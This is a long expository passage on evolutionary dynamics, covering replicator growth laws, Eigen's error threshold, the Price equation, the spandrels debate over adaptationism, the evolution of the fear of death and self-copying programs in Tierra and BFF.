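Complementary RNA strands tend to stick together. Without an enzyme to keep them apart, a new copy stays attached to its template, and neither strand can serve as a template until they separate. As one type of strand becomes more common, its strands pair up again more often and spend less of their time being copied, so the type's growth slows.

The Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry and his British colleague John Maynard Smith described this and other cases with one equation for the amount x of a replicator,

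dx/dt = kx^p,

where k is a rate constant. The growth rate per copy is kx^(p − 1). If p is 1, that rate is constant, the growth is exponential and the type with the highest k takes over. If p is below 1, the rate falls as a type becomes common, which lets slower rivals persist. If p is above 1, it rises, which favors whichever type is already common. Biologists call the three outcomes survival of the fittest, of everybody and of the common.

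Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, report that almost all the artificial replicators chemists have studied grow with p below 1, typically near 1/2. At p = 1/2, the amount of each type ends up proportional to its k². A type with twice its rival's k therefore settles at 80 percent of the total, and a type with a 1 percent higher k settles at 50.5 percent, however long the two compete. Under exponential growth, the same 1 percent advantage would eliminate the rival.

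Szathmáry and Maynard Smith argue in *From Replicators to Reproducers* (1997) that the first replicators on Earth grew sub-exponentially, so that a varied population survived instead of one winner. Later work limits how much variety to expect. In the simple equation for this kind of growth, a type with x copies grows in proportion to x^p, with p below 1. Its growth rate per copy becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so no type can die out, however slowly it copies. In *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026), Kovács, Barabás and colleagues replaced the equation with a model of strands that pair up and separate. In their model, a rare type grows at a finite rate and can enter a mixture only if that rate exceeds the rate at which the strands already present are reproducing. A successful newcomer may drive out the slowest of them.

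They also considered a type whose strands never pair up again after separating, so that it grows exponentially. At most one such type can persist, and it absorbs any increase in the total amount of RNA while the others stay at the same level. In their example of ten types, five others were fast enough to persist beside the exponential type. All five copied faster than it did and grew faster when rare, but it dominated when the total amount of RNA was high because its growth did not slow down as it became common.

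Growth with p above 1 occurs when copies help one another replicate. At p = 2, the growth rate per copy is kx, so a type that starts as one strand in a thousand gains on its rival only if its k is more than 999 times as high. Something similar happens in a hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps copy the next. According to *Hypercycle*, once one ring has taken over, a more efficient ring is very unlikely to displace it. The article attributes the single genetic code to such one-time selection. That is a conjecture about events billions of years ago, but the p = 2 calculation shows how an inferior replicator could keep its place just because it arrived first.

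### Copying errors

Even a replicator that grows exponentially and has plenty of copies can disappear if it copies itself too inaccurately. The German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Take a sequence of L letters and let u be the chance of a mistake in each letter. A copy is perfect with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL).

Suppose that the best sequence makes copies σ times as fast as its mutants, that all types break up at the same rate, and that mutation almost never restores the best sequence once a copy has gone wrong. Let x be the share of the best sequence. The whole population makes copies at the average rate σx + 1 − x, while the best sequence makes perfect copies of itself at the rate σQ. Its share stops changing when the two rates are equal, which gives

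x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1).

This is above zero only if σQ is greater than 1. Substituting e^(−uL) for Q and solving for L gives the error threshold:

L < ln σ / u.

If the best sequence copies ten times as fast as its mutants (σ = 10) and each letter has a 1 percent chance of being miscopied (u = 0.01), the sequence can be at most about 230 letters long. At 100 letters, it makes up 30 percent of the population, and at 200 letters less than 4 percent. Above 230 it disappears, even though it still copies the fastest. Because the limit depends on the logarithm of σ, a sequence that copied 100 times as fast as its mutants could still be only about 460 letters long. Halving the error rate would also double the limit.

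Eigen's limit makes the origin of life harder to explain, since an enzyme that copies accurately probably needs a gene longer than inaccurate copying allows. Harmless mutations relax the limit, because the mutants replicate as well as the original. By the formula in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, the limit in the example rises to about 460 letters if half of all mutations are harmless. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated short strands that slow their own growth by pairing up, and found the error problem less severe than under exponential growth. When they reduced the supply of building blocks, however, the fittest type again displaced the others.

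Crossing the error threshold need not kill the population. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, give an example with two types. Type A has a fitness of 3 and type B a fitness of 2, but A mutates twice as often. When a quarter of B's offspring are mutants, half of A's are, and each type leaves 1.5 accurate offspring. If the mutation rate rises further, B displaces A. B can persist until half of its offspring are mutants, when it only just replaces itself.

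Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested whether a slower copier wins at high mutation rates. Their organisms were small computer programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for processor time. From each of 40 ancestors they derived two populations in identical environments, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete across a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

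The slower programs won because mutations damaged them less. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape in which nearby points are similar genotypes and height is the rate of replication. The fast programs were on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations sharply reduced replication, and the slow ones were on lower, flatter ground. The team called the result "survival of the flattest". In an announcement from Caltech, where he worked, Wilke said that organisms can "trade replication speed for robustness against mutations". The team expected asexual bacteria to behave similarly, and *Major Results*, a summary of Wilke's research on OpenWetWare, cites two studies that have since observed the effect in laboratory populations of RNA-based pathogens.

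The claim that the best replicator spreads still holds here if "best" means having the most accurate and viable descendants, because the flattest type is then also the fittest. But this definition includes how well a program's mutants do, which cannot be determined from the program's own copying speed.

### Rivals that beat one another in a circle

Types with fixed growth rates can be ranked from best to worst. Some contests have no such ranking because a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, an effect called frequency dependence. In Fisher's sex-ratio argument, for example, an allele for having more sons does well only while sons are scarce.

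In 2002, the American biologist Benjamin Kerr and his colleagues studied a circular contest among strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some strains release a toxin called a colicin, which usually harms the strain itself because cells may burst to release it. Sensitive strains die from the toxin, while resistant strains survive it but grow more slowly than sensitive ones. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, describes how producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outcompete producers.

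Kerr's team found that toxin-producing, resistant and sensitive strains all persisted when they grew on a solid surface, where cells competed mainly with their neighbors. Each strain kept losing patches to one rival and taking patches from the other. In a shaken flask, the toxin reached every cell. The sensitive strain died out first, even though it would have grown fastest without the toxin, and the resistant strain then displaced the producers.

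A circular contest can also reward a weak competitor. Suppose that A beats B at rate a, B beats C at rate b and C beats A at rate c, and let A, B and C also stand for the shares of the three types. In the simplest model,

dA/dt = A(aB − cC),

dB/dt = B(bC − aA),

dC/dt = C(cA − bB).

All three shares stay constant when A, B and C are in the ratio b : c : a. If the three rates are equal, each type has a third of the population. If a is only half as large as b and c, A and B each have 40 percent and C has 20 percent. A gains from being a weaker competitor because it harms B less, and B holds down C, the type that beats A. *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* describes three *E. coli* strains engineered to form such a circle. Each strain produces a different toxin and is immune to the toxin of the strain it attacks. The weakest strain came to dominate.

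### Copying without error

Selection cannot preserve a good type if copying errors are too frequent, but without errors it eventually has no variation to act on. *Molecular evolution between chemistry and biology* describes both extremes. With no mutation, the population ends up containing only the fittest type. When the copying process inserts right and wrong letters equally often, every sequence becomes equally common, because offspring no longer resemble their parents.

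When copying is perfect, selection continues among the types already present until only one remains, or until the remaining types reach a stable mixture or are equally fit. If conditions then change, the population cannot adapt. If Spiegelman's strands had all been identical and copied perfectly, none would have resisted the chemical that slowed copying.

Nearly perfect copying has a similar effect over ordinary periods. In a population of a million in which one copy in a billion contains an error, a new variant appears about once in 1,000 generations. Even if every variant had a 1 percent advantage, chance would eliminate 98 percent of them, so one would become established about every 50,000 generations. This matters for forecasts about future minds that could use error correction when they copy themselves.

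Selection does not necessarily preserve the copying errors that later adaptation requires. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* points out that harmful mutations reduce a lineage's fitness immediately, while the benefits of rare useful ones come much later. A type that copies more accurately can therefore spread even if its descendants adapt more slowly. The paper also notes that experimenters have seen selection favor higher mutation rates in new or changing environments.

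### The Price equation

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Let z be the amount of some trait in an individual, w its number of offspring, and Δz the average difference between its offspring's trait and its own. Bars mark averages over the population. The average trait among the offspring is the average of w(z + Δz) divided by w̄. Subtracting z̄ gives

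Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. E is the average over all parents. The average of a trait changes because individuals with more of it leave more or fewer offspring, or because offspring differ systematically from their parents.

Suppose half of a population is cautious (z = 1) and half is not (z = 0), and cautious individuals leave 1.1 offspring on average while the others leave 0.9. The covariance between caution and number of offspring is 0.05, so if offspring always resemble their parents, the cautious share rises from 50 to 55 percent. Now suppose a tenth of the offspring of cautious parents are not cautious. Biased transmission then contributes −0.055 to the change, and the cautious share falls to 49.5 percent even though cautious parents have more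 offspring.

*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture. How the equation divides a change between covariance with fitness and biased transmission depends on what one counts as a parent. A male mouse with one copy of the t-haplotype has no more pups than other males, so if one counts mice, the t spreads through biased transmission. If one counts chromosomes, the t leaves an average of 1.9 copies in every two pups and the matching chromosome leaves 0.1, so the same change appears as covariance with fitness.

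A covariance also doesn't prove that selection favored the trait itself, since luck or a useful neighboring allele can produce one. *Price's equation made clear* states that not every covariance can be interpreted in terms of selection.

By this equation, selection increases a survival drive only while the drive's covariance with fitness is positive. Among male redbacks it would be negative.

The equation also implies that selection does not remove a trait that has no effect on copying, however useless the trait is, because its expected covariance with fitness is zero. In a large population, though, an effect must be very small to be negligible. By Kimura's formula, in a population of a million, a new allele that lowers fitness by one part in ten million is 90 percent as likely to take over as one that has no effect. An allele that lowers fitness by 0.1 percent has practically no chance.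 If a trait that lowers fitness by that much were already common, it would fall from 99 to 1 percent of the population in about 9,200 generations.

A trait that doesn't reduce fitness can still disappear through luck or biased transmission. If errors destroy it in one copy in 100,000 and almost never restore it, half the population will have lost it after about 69,000 generations. More accurate copying slows this loss, and with perfect copying only luck could remove the trait.

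## The spandrels critique and the prediction of evolved drives

A trait's covariance with fitness is not enough to show that the trait is an adaptation. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) accused their colleagues of calling traits adaptations too readily. They criticized adaptationism, the practice of explaining traits mainly as adaptations. A forecast that selection will produce a survival drive is an adaptive explanation made before the trait has evolved, so the same criticism applies to it.

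The paper began as a talk at a Royal Society meeting in London in 1978. The organizers had invited Lewontin to present a dissenting view, but he disliked flying. Gould recalls in *The Pattern of Life's History* that he gave the talk instead and wrote nearly all of the paper.

### The spaces under the dome

The central dome of St. Mark's in Venice rests on four rounded arches that meet at right angles. Between each pair of neighboring arches is a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. Putting a round dome on four arches always leaves four such spaces, and artists decorated these with mosaics. Each mosaic shows an evangelist above a man pouring water from a pitcher, who represents one of four biblical rivers. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces exist to hold them. Gould and Lewontin compared this mistake to the reasoning of Dr. Pangloss,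 the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who held that noses exist to carry spectacles.

Gould and Lewontin argued that adaptationists divide an organism into traits and explain each one as the best design for some function. If a trait turns out to be less than ideal, they said, adaptationists call it a compromise among competing demands, so the whole organism still counts as the best possible.

The human chin shows how dividing an organism into traits can go wrong. The lower jaw grows as two regions, the part that holds the teeth and the bone beneath it. On the account that Gould and Lewontin favored, both regions shrank during human evolution, but the tooth-bearing part shrank faster and left the lower edge sticking out. Selection may never have acted on chins. A biologist who treats the chin as a separate trait will also mistake it for a feature added to the ancestral jaw, when adult humans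 have kept juvenile proportions.

A trait's present use may also fail to explain its form. A sign beside the model *Tyrannosaurus* at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that its tiny arms helped it get up after lying down. Gould and Lewontin accepted that the animal used its arms for something, but its ancestors had longer arms, so a biologist has to explain why the arms shrank. Gould and Lewontin suspected a side effect of the changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Researchers cannot observe how *Tyrannosaurus* got up, but they can test the growth explanation by comparing how the proportions of related animals change with size.

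### Explanations that cannot fail

Gould and Lewontin wrote that they would object less to adaptive explanation if a lack of evidence could lead biologists to reject it. When one adaptive explanation fails, they argued, biologists tend to propose another. For example, researchers had explained the shape of Inuit faces as protection against cold, and later as a way to withstand strong chewing forces. If biologists have no replacement, they assume that one exists or blame their ignorance of how the organism lives.

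Gould and Lewontin's most detailed example is a study of jealousy in birds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the resident males were away, and counted the males' attacks when they returned. He did this three times at each nest, ten days apart, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterward. Before the eggs were laid, the males often attacked both the model and their own mates. Afterward they attacked the model less and their mates hardly at all. Barash concluded that males guard against adultery while another male could still father the young.

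Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might have recognized the dummy when they saw it again. Barash could have checked by showing other males the model for the first time after egg-laying, but he had not. Eugene Morton and his colleagues repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and saw no attacks on mates at any stage. Females attacked a stuffed female more than males attacked the stuffed male. Morton's team did not count these results against Barash's explanation. They suggested that replacement mates are scarce for eastern bluebirds and plentiful for mountain bluebirds, so only male mountain bluebirds can be possessive and still expect to find another mate if they lose one. They added that any careful study would presumably agree with evolutionary theory, and Gould and Lewontin asked in response "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

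Two small experiments cannot show how common the fault was, but the case is a useful warning about inferring motives from behavior. Barash's counts fit both a male that guards his paternity and a male that reacts to any stranger until he gets used to it.

### Other ways to get a trait

Gould and Lewontin listed several alternatives to direct adaptation. One is chance, which matters most when many genes affect a trait, because selection on each gene is then weak. Another is that selection acted on a different trait, and the one being explained came with it. For example, some mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived patches of fungus reproduce while they are still larvae. The young eat their mother from the inside, and a few days later their own young eat them. The advantage is rapid breeding, and the mother's larval shape comes with it.

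Selection can also spread a trait without improving an organism's design. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread, but if the food supply stays the same, the extra young die and no individual is better suited to its surroundings. Organisms can also fit their surroundings without selection for that fit. A coral may suit the local current because the current shaped it as it grew. Finally, populations can adapt to the same conditions in different ways. *Cerion* land snails on windy Bahamian coasts have white, thick, squat shells, but these develop through 12 different combinations of growth patterns. The combination found on each island may depend only on history.

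Organisms also find uses for structures that are already there, as the mosaic artists did. The German paleontologist Adolf Seilacher found that one pattern of slanting lines recurs on the shells of many mollusks, often where no animal can see it because the mollusk lives buried in sediment. He thought it came from the way the shells grow. In one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, translucent triangles in this pattern let light through to algae living inside, but that use doesn't explain why the pattern is so widespread.

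Gould and Lewontin gave most weight to constraints of the body plan, the basic arrangement that a group of animals inherits. Humans are imperfectly built for walking upright, for instance, because much of their body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Early stages of development are especially resistant to change, since an error there disturbs everything that follows. Olson (2019) notes that their paper never defined "constraint", although the argument depends on the term. Without a definition, it is hard to distinguish a form that cannot develop from one that develops but is then eliminated by selection.

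### Useful parts that evolved for something else

Williams had separated a trait's function from its incidental effects, but useful traits with no function in his sense had no name until Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed one in *Exaptation*. An exaptation is a feature that raises fitness now but evolved for a different use, or for none.

Gould and Vrba's main example of exaptation is feathers. The earliest known bird, *Archaeopteryx*, had a full covering of feathers but could probably fly only in the simplest way. A common hypothesis is that feathers first provided insulation, larger ones on the arms then helped in catching insects, and flight came later. Gould and Vrba wrote that finding a small running dinosaur with feathers would show that early feathers were exaptations for flight. In 1996, Chinese paleontologists described *Sinosauropteryx*, a small running dinosaur with a coat of simple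 filaments that most specialists regard as early feathers.

By-product explanations can also be wrong, so they need as much testing as adaptive ones. Female spotted hyenas have a clitoris as large as a penis and a false scrotum, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the female organs had evolved for this greeting. Gould and Vrba proposed instead that females had evolved high levels of androgens, or male sex hormones, which made them large and dominant, and that the organs were a side effect that hyenas later used in greeting. They cited a finding that male and female spotted hyenas had similar androgen levels in their blood, while in related species females had much lower levels than males. But when researchers later gave pregnant hyenas drugs that block androgens, their daughters were still born with a penis-like clitoris, so androgens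 cannot be the whole cause.

Gould and Vrba accepted that the human brain evolved by selection for some set of functions, but held that most of what it now does to help people survive is exaptation. Reading is a clear example, since writing is far too recent for selection to have built brains for it.

Some biologists consider the word "exaptation" useless because, they argue, every adaptation modifies something older, so nearly everything is an exaptation. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, gives the example of penguins, whose wings became better suited to swimming over time. Gould and Vrba had allowed for such cases by describing most complex features as a mixture, in which a part takes on a new use and selection then refines it. The word is most useful for parts that had no function before their present one, because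 "adaptation for something else" does not describe them.

### Replies to the critique

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the architectural example. The curved triangles under a dome are properly called pendentives, and builders can support a dome in other ways, such as on brackets or on small arches across the corners. Dennett argued that the builders of St. Mark's chose pendentives partly because they were good surfaces for mosaics, which would make them adaptations. Steadman, in *The spandrels of San Marco or rather the pendentives*, accepts that the flat triangles above ordinary arches are leftover pieces but does not think the same of the pendentives in St. Mark's. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that the pendentives' number and triangular shape were still unavoidable consequences of the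 design.

Both sides can be right. A builder who chooses pendentives cannot avoid the four triangles, but could have chosen a different design. In biology, too, whether a side effect can be avoided depends on the available variation. If some individuals had grown large heads without small arms, selection could have separated the two traits.

Dennett also denied that anyone had seriously believed every feature is an adaptation, and he thought adaptationist reasoning was the best way to find hidden constraints. The *Tyrannosaurus* example supports him to some extent, because anyone who calls the small arms a by-product has to assume that something else, such as a larger head, was an advantage.

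The British biologist John Maynard Smith defended the use of optimality models, in which biologists calculate the best option open to an organism and compare it with what the organism does. Geoffrey Parker's work on yellow dung flies is a well-known example. Parker measured how long a male needs to find and guard his next mate, and how the share of eggs he fertilizes rises with the length of copulation, with each extra minute adding less. The model predicted a best copulation time of about 41 minutes, and the flies averaged about 36. Maynard Smith argued that such a comparison tests the biologist's assumptions about what the fly can do and what it loses by each option, not whether flies are optimal. The five-minute gap therefore suggests that an assumption is wrong.

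If the biologist then adjusts the model until it fits, Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies again unless the adjusted model predicts something new. Parker later added body size to his model, which then predicted that larger males would copulate for less time because they transfer sperm faster. Observations of the flies match this prediction.

Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, answered with a parody that includes a song in the style of Gilbert and Sullivan. David Queller, an American biologist who studies social insects, wanted to show that colorful writing can mislead readers as easily as it informs them, and his title is unfair to Gould and Lewontin in the way he thought they had been unfair to others. He also made a serious defense of adaptive stories as hypotheses that take time to test, though he admitted that biologists who studied social behavior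 in the 1970s had produced them faster than evidence. By 1995, he thought, much of that work was passing its tests, while papers that cited Gould and Lewontin often considered the alternatives, rejected them and settled on an adaptive explanation. That is some evidence against the critique, although it also means that researchers had begun to check the alternatives. Queller called the episode an attempted "intellectual lynching" of sociobiology, the study of social behavior in terms of evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this account of the history, because the argument over adaptationism is older and broader than the quarrel over sociobiology.

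### Three claims under one name

Much of the dispute continued because the two sides were discussing different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates them:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and variation so plentiful, that selection alone largely predicts how evolution turns out.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the central problem of biology and that selection solves it, however rare selection may be.
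- Methodological adaptationism holds that biologists do best to start by looking for good design.

None of these implies another. Williams, for example, relied on selection to explain design but told biologists to invoke adaptation only as a last resort. Godfrey-Smith thinks that Dawkins mostly defends the explanatory claim, so Dawkins can concede that much of evolution is not adaptive and call those parts boring.

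The three claims need different kinds of support. To test the empirical claim, Steven Orzack and Sober proposed fitting a selection-only model to many traits and checking whether adding chance and constraint improves the fit. Godfrey-Smith prefers to compare models of similar complexity, so that a model based on chance or growth is tested on equal terms. Biologists can also compare species. If a species resembles distant relatives that live the same way more than close relatives that live differently in some trait, selection has overcome ancestry for that trait.

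The methodological claim has to be judged by its results. The biologist Ernst Mayr credited every advance in physiology to asking what an organ is for. A critic could accept this for hearts and kidneys but doubt it for human behavior. Downes (2015), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design*, argues that evolutionary psychologists hold a view close to explanatory adaptationism, and that this view is a poor principle for organizing research on human behavior.

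Only the empirical claim bears directly on forecasts, because anyone who predicts that selection will give a population a certain drive assumes that selection is strong enough, and variation broad enough, to produce it. Selection's importance in explaining eyes does not show that these conditions hold for the drive.

### What genomes added

When Gould and Lewontin wrote their critique, geneticists disagreed about how much genetic variation was due to selection. Kimura held that most molecular differences are neutral and spread by chance. DNA sequences later let geneticists estimate the share due to selection.

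In 1991 the American geneticists John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared one gene in three closely related species of fruit fly. They counted the DNA changes that alter the gene's protein and the "silent" changes that do not. Between species, 7 differences altered the protein and 17 were silent, while within species 2 altered it and 42 were silent. If all the changes were neutral, the ratio of protein-altering to silent differences should be similar between and within species, which predicts about 17 × 2/42, or 0.8, protein-altering differences between species. The excess suggests that selection spread about six of the seven.

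Later studies applied the same reasoning to many genes. One estimated that selection spread about 45 percent of the protein changes between two fruit fly species. Another put the figure for humans and chimpanzees at 10 to 20 percent. These estimates depend on assumptions about slightly harmful mutations and past population sizes. Even so, they make strong empirical adaptationism hard to maintain for human proteins. It is harder still to maintain for the rest of the genome, since a 2014 study estimated that selection is currently preserving only about 8 percent of the human genome. The estimates are less informative about complex organs, which even Kimura's supporters attributed to selection.

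Genome data can also show that selection acted without showing what it favored. A variant of the gene *EDAR* is very common in East Asia, and the DNA around it indicates that it spread rapidly. Its carriers have thicker hair and more sweat glands, and their front teeth are more often shovel-shaped. When researchers put the variant into mice, it also changed the mammary glands. Researchers have proposed several possible advantages, including sweating in a humid climate and supplying nutrients in breast milk. Not all of the variant's effects are adaptations, although they all became common together.

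### Explaining backward and predicting forward

A biologist explaining a known trait can look at its form, at related species and sometimes at fossils, and choose among a few candidate causes. Predicting an unknown trait also requires knowing which variants will arise, what disadvantages each will have and what else will change with it.

In 1979 the American biologist Russell Lande published an equation that shows why the last item matters. Suppose that animals vary in caution and in foraging speed, both measured in units that give each trait a genetic variance of 1. Let selection favor both, with a strength of 0.1 for caution and 0.3 for speed. Each strength is the rise in relative fitness per unit of the trait while the other trait stays fixed. Suppose also that many alleles that make an animal faster make it less cautious, which gives the traits a genetic covariance of −0.5. The average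 caution then changes each generation by

1 × 0.1 + (−0.5) × 0.3 = −0.05.

The population becomes less cautious, although among equally fast animals the cautious ones leave more young. A forecast based only on the benefit of caution would get the direction wrong. If alleles that increase caution without reducing speed later appear, the trend may reverse, but one cannot tell from the equation whether they will appear.

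Forward prediction can still succeed. Hamilton's formula for sex ratios worked because he knew the options and could calculate what each one yielded. More strikingly, in the 1970s the American biologist Richard Alexander predicted how a mammal with sterile workers, like those of ants, would live if one existed. A colony would live in a safe, expandable burrow in hard tropical soil and feed on large tubers. A mammalogist at one of his talks told him that this sounded like the naked mole-rat. In 1981 Jennifer Jarvis reported that a naked mole-rat colony has one breeding female and many non-breeding workers.

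Alexander generalized from a social system that had evolved many times in insects and predicted the conditions in which it could evolve again. His argument did not predict what motivates a worker to dig. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* recommends similar modesty in theory: finding principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that a particular trait evolved under those conditions.

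### One advantage, several possible motives

A correct prediction that a behavior will evolve does not establish the motive behind it. A small bird that feeds its young could recognize its own chicks and care about them, or it could feed whatever begs in its nest. As long as all the chicks in the nest are its own, both dispositions produce the same number of surviving young, so selection favors neither. Reed warblers have the second disposition. When a cuckoo lays in their nest, they keep feeding the cuckoo chick even after it has pushed out their eggs and grown much larger than they are.

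The same holds for staying alive. An animal can avoid hawks because it fears certain moving shapes, because it likes cover or because it understands that hawks would kill it. Only the third resembles a general survival drive. If all three prevent equally many deaths, they have the same effect on fitness, and which one evolves depends on what the animal's nervous system can most easily produce.

### Is the human fear of death an adaptation?

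Humans are a good test case because they can say that they want to go on living. In 1986 the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon introduced terror management theory, which assumes that people share an instinct for self-preservation with other animals and that knowing they will die creates a potential for terror. In 2006 Lee Kirkpatrick and Carlos Navarrete objected that selection is more likely to produce separate responses to particular dangers than a general survival instinct. Gould's account of the brain suggests that the fear of death might be a by-product that arises when people, whose minds evolved to plan and to fear specific things, realize that they will die.

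Some evidence favors separate responses over one general drive. Phobias of snakes and heights are much more common than phobias of cars, which kill far more people in rich countries. If one general drive produced fear, people should mostly fear what they know to be deadly. Laboratory-raised monkeys learned to fear toy snakes by watching videos of other monkeys reacting with fear to snakes. When Michael Cook and Susan Mineka edited the videos so that the monkeys seemed to be reacting to flowers, the monkeys that watched them did not learn to fear flowers.

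Brain damage can also remove some fears and leave others. A woman known as S.M. lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, to a rare disease. She handles snakes without fear and has said she felt none when a man held a knife to her throat, though she understands that knives kill. But she panicked when researchers had her inhale air with 35 percent carbon dioxide, which causes a feeling of suffocation.

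These findings make it unlikely that most human self-protection comes from a single inborn drive, but they do not show where the explicit fear of death comes from. Children are wary of heights years before most of them understand, at around five to seven, that death is permanent and comes to everyone. Both accounts predict this delay, because children need a concept of death before they can fear it, whether or not selection favored the fear.

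Better evidence would come from features that only one account predicts. If the fear is an adaptation, then in conditions like those of the past, people who inherited more of it should have left more surviving descendants than people who had the same specific fears but less of this one. By Hamilton's reasoning, it should also weaken as people become less able to have children or help relatives. If it is a by-product, its strength should vary with the abilities that produce it, such as imagining the future, and should not adjust separately to reproductive prospects.

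Surveys often find that older people report less fear of death than younger adults. This fits the adaptive account, but older people have also had longer to get used to the idea, much as Barash's bluebirds had time to get used to the dummy. Comparing people of the same age with and without dependent relatives would control for this. Even then, a parent's stronger fear might be concern for the children, which could keep the parent alive just as well.

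## What evolves among self-copying programs

Researchers can record every generation of programs that copy themselves, whereas they have to infer how selection shaped the human fear of death from people alive today. Several groups have filled a computer's memory with such programs, given them no goal and observed what became common.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes the best known of these systems, Tierra (Spanish for Earth). Thomas Ray, an American ecologist, ran his programs on a virtual computer (software that imitates a machine), partly so that they could not escape and spread like viruses. Its memory, which he called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. Each run began with one 80-instruction program, the "ancestor", which Ray had written to debug the system and which only copied itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its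 length from their positions, reserved a block of memory that long and copied its instructions there one by one. The copy then received its own virtual processor and did the same.

Variation came from errors that Ray built in. The system flipped one random bit in memory for about every 10,000 instructions it executed, and one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. Copying errors alone affected 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's offspring. Instructions also occasionally gave slightly wrong results.

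A queue called the reaper removed old programs. It began deleting the program at the top after about 400,000 instructions, when the soup was 80 percent full, with some 375 programs. New programs joined at the bottom. A program moved up when it executed an instruction that caused an error, and could move down by correctly executing either of two difficult instructions. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that without the reaper the creatures would live forever, leaving no room for new ones.

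Ray gave the programs no goal, but he decided that they would compete for memory and processor time. He could also adjust how much processor time large programs got relative to small ones, which determined whether selection favored small programs, large ones or neither.

Programs too short to copy themselves usually appeared within the first few million instructions. In one case, a mutation turned a marker in the middle of the ancestor into the marker for its end. The mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Programs in Tierra can read and run the code in one another's blocks but can't write there, so the offspring reproduced by running a neighbor's copying routine. Ray called such programs parasites, although they harmed their hosts only by competing with them.

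The parasite had the advantage in a setting that favored small programs, but it could not take over. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their failed searches counted as errors, which moved them up the reaper queue, and the hosts recovered. With mutation switched off, the two populations rose and fell in cycles.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it persisted alongside the ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could persist with the resistant type. Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, measured themselves again after every copy and stored their own position and length in the processor. When a parasite ran this code, its processor stored the host's position and length, and it copied the host from then on.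 The parasites died out. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only beside others of their kind, followed by 27-instruction programs that settled between them and took over their processors.

The hyper-parasite measured itself after every copy, whether or not a parasite was nearby. Its code did not detect parasites, although it looks like self-defense. Selection may have favored the code because it made parasites copy the host. If so, that was its function, but nothing in the program corresponds to a motive.

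Ray described evolution in Tierra as open-ended, but his longest runs are mixed evidence. In runs that favored no particular size, program lengths stayed near 80 for 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million. Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, although the mutation rate had not changed. At Ray's usual copying error rates, a program of 1,000 instructions would average 0.4 to 1 error per copy, so only about 37 to 67 percent of its copies would be exact. Ray suggested that the genomes may have "melted", which is roughly what one would expect from Eigen's error threshold.

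Later researchers doubted that the growth was open-ended. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* states that Tierra and Avida, where Wilke's team found that slower programs won at high mutation rates, produce many new forms at first "yet ultimately peter out". In 1998 the American philosopher Mark Bedau and his colleagues proposed a test that *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still considers the best available. To pass, a system must keep producing new traits that last, and either the number of traits or their average accumulated activity must grow without limit. According to *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Bedau applied his measures to Tierra and other artificial systems, and none reached the last of his four classes of evolutionary behavior. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) reports that most such systems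 still reach a plateau in complexity.

### Copying that nobody wrote

Ray supplied the first self-copying program himself, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) began without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and treated each string as a program in a language called BFF. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are BFF instructions, and most of the others do nothing. In each round, the system joined randomly chosen pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then cut it in two and returned the halves to the memory. The instructions can change bytes anywhere in the joined string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The system did not score the programs, and their number never changed.

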